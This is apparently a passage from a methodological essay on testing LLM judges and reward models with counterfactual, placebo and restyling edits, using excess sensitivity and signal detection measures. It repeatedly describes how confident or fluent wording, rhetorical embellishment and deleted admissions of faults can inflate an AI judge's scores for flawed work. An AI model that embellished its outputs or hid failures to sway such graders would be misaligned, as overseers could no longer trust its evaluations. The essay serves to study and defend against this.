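Suppose an experimenter asks for a more confident version of a flawed solution, and the rewriter also repairs the algebra. The second rewrite starts from the repaired text, so it cannot restore the original error. This would be harmless if tone and correctness contributed separately to the score, because the repair would raise the scores of both rewrites equally. But the experimenter wanted to know how confidence affects the score of flawed reasoning, and both texts are now sound. A judge that is affected by confidence only when the reasoning is flawed would therefore appear robust.

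Deletions cause a related problem. A rewriter that makes an agent sound confident may drop its admission that a page never loaded. When asked for a plainer tone, the same rewriter may invent a different admission. The unintended change then depends on the direction of the rewrite, so the estimated effect of tone includes the effect of disclosing a fault.

The sum itself can also fail. One way to combine a process reward model's step scores is to take the minimum, on the reasoning that a solution is only as good as its worst step. In this invented example, confident wording raises the score of step 3 from 0.6 to 0.9 and step 2 contains an error:

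| Version | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: plain, with the error | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.57 |
| Ideal comparison: confident, with the error | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| First rewrite: confident, error repaired | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Second rewrite: plain, error repaired | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 |

With the minimum, confidence has no true effect on the flawed solution, because step 2 sets the score whether or not the tone is confident. The single rewrite gives an estimate of +0.7 and the double rewrite +0.3. With the mean, the true effect is +0.1, and the double rewrite recovers it exactly. The minimum can also hide a real effect of tone if the rewriter damages a step, because that step then sets the score of both rewrites.

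Pass/fail verdicts have the same problem, since a repaired trace may pass in either tone. Applying the method to the underlying numerical scores is therefore safer, using per-step scores where they exist. But a step's score can depend on the steps before it, so an early repair may change how much tone affects the scores of later steps.

### Comparing rewrites with other rewrites

Another way to cancel the effect of rewriting is to write two new versions of each original, in opposite directions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, did this with 120 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each rewrote every paper along six rhetorical dimensions, and five models reviewed the results. Both versions in a pair come from one pass by the same model, so they also avoid the problem of typos that disappear a half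 at a time. These are the average changes in overall rating, relative to the original paper, for four of the dimensions:

| Dimension | Stronger version | Weaker version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on evidence | +0.289 | −0.303 | 0.592 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 | 0.540 |
| Prominence of contributions | +0.192 | +0.049 | 0.143 |
| Formality of technical language | +0.142 | +0.034 | 0.108 |

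Making the contributions *less* prominent also raised the rating slightly, so part of the 0.192 increase from making them more prominent probably comes from the rewriting itself. The difference between the two increases, 0.143, is the better estimate of the effect of prominence.

In *Style over Substance?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 504 original ICLR papers significantly higher than their high-confidence rewrites, and also higher than their low-confidence rewrites. A preference for less confident writing can't alone explain both results. Either rewriting itself lowered the scores, or the originals were already close to the level of confidence that these two models score highest. Comparisons with the originals can't distinguish these explanations, because the originals are not neutral in style.

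The opposite-directions design measures the distance between two styles, not how much an agent would gain by embellishing its ordinary writing, which may fall anywhere between them.

Using more than one rewriting model guards against mistaking one model's habits for a property of the judge. When Li and colleagues pushed all six dimensions in the positive direction at once, the average rating rose by 0.376 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and by only 0.033 with GPT-5.5. Opus may write more persuasively, or it may have changed more of the content. Both models had instructions to preserve the findings, but the automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, labels and code, and both models could rework captions, tables and the presentation of results.

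### Placebo edits

An experimenter can estimate the effect of a rewrite's unintended changes with a control edit, which goes through a similar process but should not change the score, such as a neutral paraphrase. The experimenter then subtracts its effect from the effect of the real edit. The control edit works like a placebo in a drug trial, which shows how much patients improve without the active ingredient.

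In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used placebos to test whether automatic reviewers notice broken logic. They made 391 damaged versions of 133 published papers, for example by turning a correlation into a causal claim. They also made 540 placebo versions by switching between active and passive sentences or American and British spelling, adding small language errors, or rearranging the layout. The two kinds of edits changed similar amounts of text.

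None of the automatic reviewers, which used models such as GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, changed its score, sentiment or attention to soundness significantly more in response to the damage than to the placebos. But the placebo edits alone changed the content of the reviews, and the overlap between the points in the old and new versions ranged from 27% to 57%. Anyone who compared only the reviews of the damaged papers with those of the originals would have found many new comments and might have concluded that the reviewers had spotted the faults.

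Dycke and Gurevych also checked that their method could detect a real response. They simulated a reviewer that mentioned each fault and lowered its score, and the difference from the placebos was then significant on all three measures. Such a check matters for any test that finds no effect, including one used to claim that a judge is immune to confident wording.

A placebo edit controls only for the unintended changes it shares with the real edit. Changing the spelling of "colour", for example, won't reproduce the unintended changes a model makes when it rewrites every thought in a trace to sound decisive. The placebo for that experiment should have the same model rewrite every thought, with an instruction to keep the tone unchanged.

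### Checking and restricting the edits

People can also inspect the edits directly. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators judged that 90.2% of the sampled edits damaged the paper's soundness as intended, but that only 79.4% were minimal, even though the procedure aimed for minimal changes. The annotators also often disagreed about whether an edit had damaged soundness, with an agreement score of 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

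*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) has human annotators decide which edits change the correct verdict and requires agreement of at least 0.75. It also takes the models that write, verify and judge the edits from three separate families, because a verifier from the rewriter's family might miss the off-target changes that the rewriter tends to make.

Deterministic edits, which a program applies by a fixed rule, avoid most off-target changes. Examples include the format swaps of Wu and colleagues and the fixed note of Brown and colleagues. When a language model has to write the edit, a strict filter can keep the result close to a deterministic edit. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) accepts an altered sentence only if it replaces a single value and leaves the surrounding structure alone. It rejects changing "48" to "48 of her closest friends", for example,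 and limits the length ratio to exclude other large changes. Such rules suit false claims about a date or price, but they can't produce a confident tone, which is spread over the whole trace.

Matching lengths is a simple way to remove one common unintended change from a comparison, but a rule that limits the length of only one response can create a new bias. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench required the preferred response to be no longer than the rejected one. As a result, the shorter response was correct in 59.7% of pairs, and a judge could beat chance by choosing it. Allowing the same length difference in either direction would avoid this, provided the experimenter then checks how often the shorter response is correct.

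In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object to edited text more generally, arguing that even a careful human edit only approximates what the text would have been if the attribute had been different from the start. They instead generate both versions from one specification. A causal graph defines which attributes influence others, and a persona and a template supply background detail. To make the counterfactual, they change one attribute, update everything that depends on it, keep the background fixed and have a language model write the text again.

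An experimenter could use this method to write plain and confident traces from the same list of actions, so that neither is a rewrite of the other. But the measured effect would include every change that follows from the attribute. If confident traces come out longer, the extra length counts as an effect of confidence. The texts are also synthetic, which is why Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold".

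### Training on counterfactual pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) presents CROME, a method that trains reward models on pairs made up of an answer and its rewrite. A language model first lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of these attributes, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

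These pairs also contain unintended changes, since a clearer answer may also be longer. CROME therefore attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answers the new question, so their remaining differences should not matter. Training pushes the predicted preference towards 1 for the original pairs and towards 0.5 for the ties. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between an answer and its paraphrase, but warn that paraphrasing can accidentally change the content's quality. Using an unrelated question avoids that risk because the answers need no further rewriting.

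Using Gemma-2-9B as the base model and pairwise comparison, CROME scored 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier data-augmentation method. The gain over RRM was largest on safety (12.4 points) and reasoning (7.1 points). CROME still scored 85.2% when the weaker Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on one rewriting model.

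CROME also outperformed RRM on 21 of 23 meaning-preserving transformations in a reconstruction of reWordBench, partly because it was more accurate before the transformations. Relative to their RewardBench scores, CROME lost 19.8% under the transformations and RRM lost 21.5%. Training on counterfactual pairs therefore made the reward model considerably more accurate but only slightly less sensitive to changes in presentation.

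## When should a score change, and when should it not?

Even if an edit changes only the intended attribute, the experimenter has to decide whether the score should have changed. If a rewritten solution earns two extra points, the wording may have misled the judge, or the solution may have improved. To tell which, the experimenter also has to measure how much the deserved score changed.

### Excess sensitivity

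Let S* be the correct score, meaning the score an ideal grader would give under the same instructions. An edit may alter the task x, the reasoning trace r or the outcome a. *Task sensitivity* is the resulting change in S*, and

excess sensitivity = change in S − change in S*.

If a rewrite adds a missing step worth 1 point to a solution marked out of 10, and the judge's mark rises by 3, the excess sensitivity is 3 − 1 = +2. If the judge was already a point too generous, that point is in both marks and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

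A judge can also be wrong to leave a score unchanged. If a rewrite inserts an error that should lower the score by 3 points and the judge deducts nothing, the excess sensitivity (the actual change minus the warranted change) is +3. A judge that raises a score by 3 points because of wording alone gets the same result, so an experimenter should report both changes as well as their difference. Averaging can also hide errors, since +2 on one response and −2 on another average to zero.

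Research on image classifiers made this distinction earlier. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that neural networks are too sensitive to some changes that don't matter for the task and not sensitive enough to many that do. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) defines both faults by comparing the classifier with an oracle that always gives the true label, which corresponds to S*. Fixing one fault can worsen the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small perturbations were more likely than those without such training to miss edits that changed the true label.

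Judges seem to have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues compared seven judges in four domains, with every judge set to be at least 0.90 stable under changes of register. The judges scored 0.945 for stability, so they would have done very well on a test of invariance alone, but they scored only 0.319 for responsiveness to edits that changed the substance of a claim. Their scores tended to change when a claim became broader but not when it became more definite.

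### Grading the outcome or the reasoning

Task sensitivity is zero under every edit to the reasoning only if the judge is asked to grade only the outcome. S* is then y, and M₀ equals the excess sensitivity on incorrect responses. If the judge has to grade the reasoning, S* also depends on r. A vague instruction such as "grade this solution" leaves S* undefined, because it doesn't specify how much an unjustified step should lower the score when the answer is right.

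Grades for the final answer and grades for the reasoning often disagree. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) applied an automatic measure of reasoning quality to 10,734 traces from three small models. Between 50% and 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model, came with flawed reasoning. These shares depend on the paper's cut-off for "flawed", but *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found the same problem in olympiad mathematics, where frontier models of the time often reached the right final answer through fallacious steps.

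Grading outcomes is also much easier when an answer key exists. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a maths benchmark, gave GPT-5 the correct answer and asked it only to mark each response correct or incorrect. On 70,431 runs with whole-number answers, its verdicts matched a rule-based check 99.31% of the time. The paper concludes that the judge has no systematic tendency to accept or reject, although it was more lenient than the rules in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The rules failed to extract an answer from about a quarter of the eligible runs, and those may be harder to grade.

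Language models appear to be less reliable than human graders when they grade reasoning. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 high-school exam responses to 14 problems, which experts marked step by step. Four language models then marked the same responses using the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave exactly the expert's mark on 37.9% of responses. That figure isn't directly comparable with 99%, because a mark out of 14 allows many more ways to disagree than a pass or a fail. But a second human grader, who marked 50 of the responses without seeing the first marks, matched 82% of them and was never off by 2 points or more, whereas Qwen was off by 2 points or more on 26.3% of responses.

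Using separate judges for separate criteria removes some of this difficulty. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses one judge for the final answer and four others for different kinds of faulty step. Together they agreed with human annotators more closely than a single judge assessing everything at once, with an overall F1 of 0.93. Separate judges also make it clear which S* each score should follow.

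### Reasoning as evidence

Reading the trace may still help a judge that grades only the outcome, because the judge often can't verify the answer directly and the way a solution is written is evidence of whether it is right. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that incorrect responses tend to be longer than correct ones for nearly every model it examined, even well below the length limit. A judge that scored longer responses lower would have been more accurate on these responses, even though length doesn't make an answer wrong.

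An invented example shows how much the judge's belief should move. Half of all answers are correct, and fluent traces accompany 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct, given a fluent trace) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67.

When half the answers are right, and 80% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones have fluent traces, a fluent trace should raise the judge's belief that an answer is right from 50% to 67%, and a clumsy one should lower it to 25%. If someone embellishes wrong answers until 80% of them also have fluent traces, fluency is equally common among right and wrong answers, and the judge's belief should stay at 50%. If every wrong answer becomes fluent while a fifth of the right ones remain clumsy, fluency becomes weak evidence that an answer is wrong.

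| Incorrect answers with fluent traces | Chance that a fluent answer is correct | Accuracy of passing every fluent answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 70% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 44% | 40% |

The rule "pass if fluent" is the same in all three rows. It helps on natural text but fails under manipulation because manipulation changes the population of answers. When a wrong answer's clumsy trace is made fluent, the judge's estimated probability that the answer is correct rises from 25% to 67%. All 42 points are excess sensitivity, since the answer is still wrong. However, the judge's inference is sound for the text it normally evaluates, so excess sensitivity measures how exposed a judge is to manipulation rather than how poor its inference is.

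How much fluency should move a judge's score also depends on the judge's other evidence. In this example, a fluent trace doubles the odds that an answer is correct. That raises a probability of 50% to 67%, but a probability of 5% only to about 10%. This assumes that fluency is independent of the other evidence among correct answers, and also among incorrect ones. A judge that has checked the arithmetic and found a mistake should therefore barely change its score because of fluency. If fluent wording flips a judge's verdict on an answer with such a mistake, the judge either didn't check the arithmetic or gave the wording far too much weight.

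The strength of the evidence must be measured for each set of responses, because intuition about it is unreliable. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) tested whether consecutive sentences in a trace contradict each other. Across 28 combinations of model and benchmark, this kind of coherence had no significant correlation with accuracy. Coherence could still be useful to a judge, because the comparison is between averages and could miss a link between coherence and correctness among one model's individual answers. Also, with only 28 points, a correlation below roughly 0.37 would not be significant at the usual 5% level. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) takes a more direct approach, comparing raters who see only an answer with raters who also see its justification.

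A judge can also make the reverse inference, from outcome to reasoning. In one case from Mao and colleagues, a student found the correct area of a triangle but left out the algebra for its sides and didn't explain why the other choice of conditions was invalid. The expert gave 9 marks out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro gave all 14, on the grounds that the student's mention of the law of cosines implied the missing step. The correct area is some evidence that the student could do the algebra, but the marks were for showing it.

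### Does a reward model need the question?

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models for mathematics assess whether a solution is internally consistent and give little weight to whether it solves the given problem. The paper takes the ideal reward to be the probability that a solution is correct given the question, so removing or changing the question should change the score substantially.

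They tested four reward models, three of them process reward models and one an outcome reward model. For a process reward model, they used the score of the final step. The edits were of six kinds:

- removing the question;
- replacing the question with one from another item (they call this shuffling);
- replacing the numbers in the question with random ones, while leaving the solution alone;
- removing the first half of the solution's steps;
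- removing the second half;
- removing every step and leaving only the final answer.

They first measured the absolute change in the reward after each edit, over 32 solutions per question. Removing the question changed the reward least. Removing the second half of the steps usually changed it more than removing the first half, and of all the removals, leaving only the final answer changed it most. Among the edits to the question, substituting another question had a moderate effect and substituting random numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

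Next they tested whether the reward model still ranked solutions in the same order after they removed or replaced parts of the input. They generated 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per question and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Removing the question preserved the ranking best at every number of solutions. Removing the first half of the steps changed it much more, and substituting another question also changed it noticeably.

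The last test was best-of-N selection, with the experimenters counting how often the chosen solution was correct. These are average percentages over four sets of maths problems:

| What the reward model sees | Qwen solver, 7B process reward model, best of 16 | Llama solver, outcome reward model, best of 8 | Llama solver, process reward model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
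| Question and full solution | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question removed | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| First half of steps removed | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Another question substituted | 64.7 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

Xu and colleagues describe the loss from removing the question as minor, which is true with the Qwen solver but hard to say of the much weaker Llama solver. With Qwen, selection added only 3 points even when the question was included. With Llama, selection by the outcome reward model added 10.4 points, and removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points. For the process reward model, it reduced a gain of 8.2 points by 1.9. The question therefore accounted for roughly a quarter of the benefit with Llama.

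The bigger problem is that the experiment never measures the change in S*, and several of its results look different once we account for that change.

*Removing the question.* Many solutions reveal their question. One that begins "Sam has 12 apples and eats 5, so we subtract to find how many are left" contains nearly everything the problem did. Without the question, the correct score is the solution's average chance of being right over the questions that could have led to it. If only one question fits, removing it should hardly change the score. A stable reward may mean that the reward model ignores the question or that it has recovered the question from the solution. To distinguish these cases, one could have another model try to reconstruct each question from its solution alone, then check whether the reward drops where the reconstruction fails.

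*Altering the numbers.* Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones makes a correct solution wrong, so its reward should fall from near 1 to near 0. A solution that was already wrong should normally keep its low reward. The experiment takes absolute changes over all solutions together, which hides this difference. A perfect reward model would also have shown large changes, probably the largest on GSM8K, where most solutions are correct before the numbers are altered (the 7B Qwen solver gets 95.7% right without selection).

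When the question is replaced with another, none of the candidate solutions answers it, so they all deserve a low reward and there is no good reason to prefer one of them. Selection should then do no better than no selection, which is almost exactly what happened with the Llama solver. This result would be difficult to explain if the reward model ignored the question.

Removing the second half of a solution usually removes the final answer too, so the remaining text is not yet right or wrong. Leaving only the final answer is a cleaner test because the outcome stays the same. The large score changes in that test show that the reward depends on the written steps. But if the reward model can't verify the answer without the steps, they were its evidence, and removing them should make it less certain. Bare answers are also unlike anything in the training data of a model that scores steps.

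The experiment shows that these reward models respond strongly when a solution doesn't match its question. Testing whether they also understand the problem would take two different edits to the question. The first would change the right answer while every number in the solution still matches, for instance by asking how many apples Sam ate instead of how many are left. The second would change a number that the solution doesn't need, so the answer stays the same. A model that only checks for surface matches would change its score after the second edit but not the first.

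More recent evidence also suggests that reward models take the question into account. *Poolwise* (2026) scores one response against its own prompt and against other prompts, and checks which prompt gives the highest score. Because a reward model might score some prompts higher whatever the response, it also repeats the test with a fixed reply in place of the response. With the fixed reply, the original prompt beat random ones about 20% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. Against three closely related tasks, however, two reward models still favoured the original prompt with the fixed reply in 43% and 47% of cases, where chance is 25%. With the real response, the rates were 94% to 97%. For those two models, part of the apparent match between question and response is a preference for the prompt itself.

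### When an edit makes the item harder

An edit can leave the correct score unchanged and still make it harder to find. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) show in *Brittlebench* how large this effect can be for models that answer questions rather than judge answers. They paraphrased the questions in eight standard benchmarks or added typos, extra spaces, padding characters or irrelevant context. Each edit had to preserve the right answer and everything in the question needed to reach it. GPT-5 checked 2,400 examples of the four kinds of edit most likely to break this rule and found 5 failures.

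The most damaging word-level edit still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points over six multiple-choice benchmarks, and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning enabled, lost 9.3 points. Padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 points. Paraphrasing by GPT-4o had little effect on most models' accuracy, though GPT-5 lost 5.7 points. Even a single type of edit changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

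Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from unstable ones. Let Y be 1 if a model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, over all questions and wordings. Then

variance of Y = variance between questions' average scores + average variance within a question across wordings.

If a model always gets one question right and gets another right in half of its wordings, the variance between questions is 0.0625 and the average variance across wordings of the same question is 0.125, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the total variance. In the experiment, wording accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because each model answered each wording only once, so any variation between attempts at the same wording is counted as sensitivity to wording.

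A judge without an answer key has to solve at least part of the problem itself, so it probably inherits some of this instability. Suppose a typo in the question makes the judge accept more wrong answers. S* hasn't changed, so the whole effect counts as excess sensitivity, even though the cause is worse maths rather than manipulation. The direction of the errors can help distinguish the two, because a harder item should cause mistakes on both right and wrong answers, while embellishment mainly raises scores.

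RealMath-Eval raises the same issue for the responses. Mao and colleagues had language models write 224 solutions to the same 14 problems in the manner of students, and human experts marked these too. All four judges did better on the model-written solutions:

| Judge | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2 or more, students | Off by 2 or more, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
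| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

Students write less tidily than language models, so the judges may have been reacting to style. To test this, the experimenters took 72 student responses on which the judge's score had been off by at least 2 points and had a language model rewrite them in a standard textbook format. They told the model to keep every error and omission and didn't show it the problem, which made it harder for the model to correct the work by accident. After the rewrite, the judge's scores were still off by at least 2 points on 88.9% of the responses and matched the expert's mark exactly on only 2.8%. Mao and colleagues conclude that the judges struggle with how students reason, not just with how they write.

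Restyling probably accounts for only some of the 8 improvements among the 72 responses. The experimenters chose these responses because their first marks were far off, and judges' marks vary, so marking the unchanged text again would probably have brought a few marks closer to the right value too. They don't report doing this. If restyling helped less than it appears to have, the case against untidy formatting as the main cause is a little stronger.

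Two other details weaken the experiment. The judge's instructions listed clarity of presentation among the criteria, although they also told it to put mathematics before formatting. Some change in its mark after restyling would therefore have been legitimate, while the expert marks used for comparison followed the steps in the marking scheme. The rewrite also may not have made the text resemble a model's writing. Mao and colleagues measured how predictable each step is to a language model, using the highest probability the model gives to any token of the next step. The average was 0.327 for faulty steps written by models and 0.110 for those written by students, and restyling lowered the students' figure to 0.060. The experiment therefore shows that tidying the text doesn't help much, but not whether the judges would do better on text that was familiar to them.

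### Controls

*An answer key* works only for outcomes, but it is the simplest source of S* because a program can confirm that the final answer is the same before and after the edit.

*Expert graders* can supply S* for the reasoning if they mark both versions in random order, without knowing which is the original. Reusing the original mark for a rewritten response, as the restyling experiment did, is unsafe because the rewriter may have filled a gap that the marking scheme penalises. The two graders in RealMath-Eval had a mean squared difference of 0.18, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.4 of a mark. An excess of that size on a single response is weak evidence, but an average over many responses can detect it.

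Giving the judge a reference answer spares it from solving the problem. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reports that models that had failed to answer a question could still accurately judge other answers to it when given the reference. If an embellished trace raises the scores of wrong answers without the reference but not with it, the judge was probably relying on the wording because it couldn't check the answer. If the effect persists, the wording sways the judge even when checking is easy. This control has limits. A judge's own knowledge can override the reference, as *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) warns, and the judges in RealMath-Eval misjudged the students' reasoning despite having a full reference solution.

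*A solvability measure* shows whether the judge could have worked out the answer unaided. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measures language models separately as solvers and as verifiers. An experimenter can do the same with a judge by having it try to solve every item several times without seeing the response, then comparing the manipulation effect on items it always solves and items it never solves. If the edit changes the question, the judge should attempt both wordings. Solving an item is only a proxy for being able to check its answer, because some answers are much easier to check than to find.

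These measurements can be combined in a *difference-in-differences* comparison, a method from economics that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Excess sensitivity has exactly this form, with the experts as the comparison group. In this invented example, a rewriter was supposed to make flawed solutions sound more confident but also supplied part of a missing step:

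| | Original | Rewritten | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mark from experts | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| Average mark from the judge | 5.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| Judge minus experts | +1.0 | +2.5 | +1.5 |

The subtraction removes both the judge's usual tendency to mark high and the real improvement. It assumes that, without the confident wording, the judge's mark would have risen by the same half point as the experts'. That is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues' judges responded weakly to changes of substance. If the judge normally moves by half a point for each point the experts move, the real improvement explains only 0.25 points of its rise, and the excess is 1.75 points. The experimenter can measure this ratio beforehand with edits of known value, such as deleting a step worth one mark.

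The same arithmetic can separate difficulty from other causes. Suppose typos in the question lower a judge's accuracy by 12 points, but by only 3 points when the judge also has the reference answer. If the typos otherwise affect the judge equally with and without the reference answer, about 9 of the 12 points come from having to solve a garbled problem.

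## Has the judge lost discrimination or only changed its threshold?

Manipulation and defences can change how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones (its discrimination), how much evidence it requires before it passes an answer (its threshold), or both. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions based on uncertain evidence, measures the two separately.

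### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that each response gives the judge some amount of evidence that it is correct, and that the judge passes the response if this amount exceeds a threshold. Correct responses produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap, so every threshold causes some errors. In the simplest version, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and both curves have the same spread. Two numbers then describe the judge:

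d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The *sensitivity* d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a judge that guesses. The *criterion* c is how far the threshold is above the midpoint between those averages, so it is positive for a strict judge and negative for a lenient one. A judge that passes 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0.

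Lowering the threshold raises both pass rates. A plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold is called a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, curve. With equal spreads, its formula is

TPR = Φ(z(FPR) + d′),

where Φ is the inverse of z. Two points on one curve differ only in threshold, while a higher curve means better discrimination. A fair comparison between two judges, or between one judge before and after a change, therefore looks at their true positive rates at the same false positive rate.

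In the invented crossed experiment described earlier, embellishment narrowed the gap between the pass rates for correct and incorrect runs from 60 points to 48. With embellishment, the judge passed 88% of the correct runs and 40% of the incorrect ones. If it had only lowered its threshold enough to pass 40% of the incorrect runs, it would have passed about 92% of the correct ones, a gap of 52 points. The lower threshold therefore accounts for about 8 of the 12 lost points, and worse discrimination for about 4.

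Embellishment that adds the same amount of evidence to every response, right or wrong, changes the pass rates exactly as a lower threshold would, so a shift in c doesn't prove that the judge applied a different standard.

### Strictness that looks like robustness

Suppose the evidence averages 0 for wrong answers and 2 for right ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that embellishment adds 0.8 to a wrong answer. A defence raises the threshold from 1 to 2 and does nothing else:

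| Threshold | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed, original | Wrong answers passed, embellished | Manipulation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 42% | +26 points |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 12% | +9 points |

Embellishment adds as much evidence as before, but the manipulation effect falls by almost two-thirds because fewer wrong answers are now close enough to the threshold for the extra evidence to matter. To find out whether a defence does more than make the judge stricter, an experimenter can raise the undefended judge's threshold until it passes the same share of unedited wrong answers as the defended judge, then compare the two judges' recall and manipulation effects. The same comparison would show whether the defences that lowered recall in *Gaming the Judge* did more than that.

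Misinformation researchers have run into the same problem with people. Bad News is an online game that teaches players to recognise manipulative techniques, and early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe a reanalysis of the published data with ROC curves. In all but two cases, the game had made players more sceptical of headlines in general without improving their discrimination. One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 Indian participants that used different headlines before and after the game, so the later set may have been easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the study with 150 participants and balanced the order of the two sets, discrimination did not improve. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* also found more scepticism with little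 if any gain in sensitivity. It adds that the ratings can't show whether players raised their threshold or found every post less convincing.

Instructions seem to affect language models in a similar way. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how well 13 models' refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones under eight families of system prompt. All 13 models were more willing to refuse when the prompt prioritised refusing than when it prioritised answering, and the average criterion for refusal fell from 0.55 to 0.30. Sensitivity changed less and did not always improve. It averaged 2.46 with prompts that prioritised answering and 2.25 with prompts that told the model to answer only when the evidence supported it. More explicit instructions increased refusals without reliably improving discrimination.

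The study tested its three proprietary models on only 28 to 30 requests each, so its conclusions rest mainly on the open-weight ones. Refusing a request is also a different task from grading an answer. Still, a warning in a judge's prompt is the same type of intervention, and much of its effect is likely to be on the threshold.

### Judging with and without the reasoning

The most useful data for separating the two effects in judges come from *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026). The researchers had language models write their reasoning followed by a short answer, then gave judges either the answer alone or the answer with the reasoning. They sampled 500 questions from each of four datasets: Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH500 (competition maths).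 They tested ten judges, classing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong and seven models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and GLM-4 families as weak.

Tu and colleagues conclude that reasoning misleads weak judges, while strong judges can sometimes use it to find errors. Qwen3-8B answered items from Natural Questions, and Qwen3-8B and Claude judged the answers with and without the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning led Qwen3-8B to change its verdict on a wrong answer from fail to pass on 34.0% of all items, compared with 0.6% for Claude.

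The judges had to reply with only "certain" if they were sure that the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise. A fail can therefore mean that the judge considered the answer wrong or was merely unsure, and each judge may require a different level of confidence before replying "certain". This may be why Claude gave a fail to about a third of the correct answers to GSM8K's school math problems when it saw no reasoning.

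Tu and colleagues define overconfidence as the proportion of incorrect answers that the judge passes, but their published table gives it as a share of all items. (Overconfidence, wrongly failed answers and correct verdicts add up to 100%.) Only 23.2% of the Natural Questions answers were correct, so Claude's overconfidence of 22.0% means it passed 22.0 / 76.8 = 29% of the incorrect ones. Claude's row for HotpotQA is unusable because its pass rates and overconfidence figures repeat Llama3-8B's and contradict the rest of the row.

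The pass rates, d′ and c below are arithmetic on the Natural Questions table, not figures that Tu and colleagues report:

| Judge | Reasoning shown | Accuracy | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | 75.8% | 91% | 29% | 1.88 | −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 84.0% | 56% | 8% | 1.59 | +0.6 |
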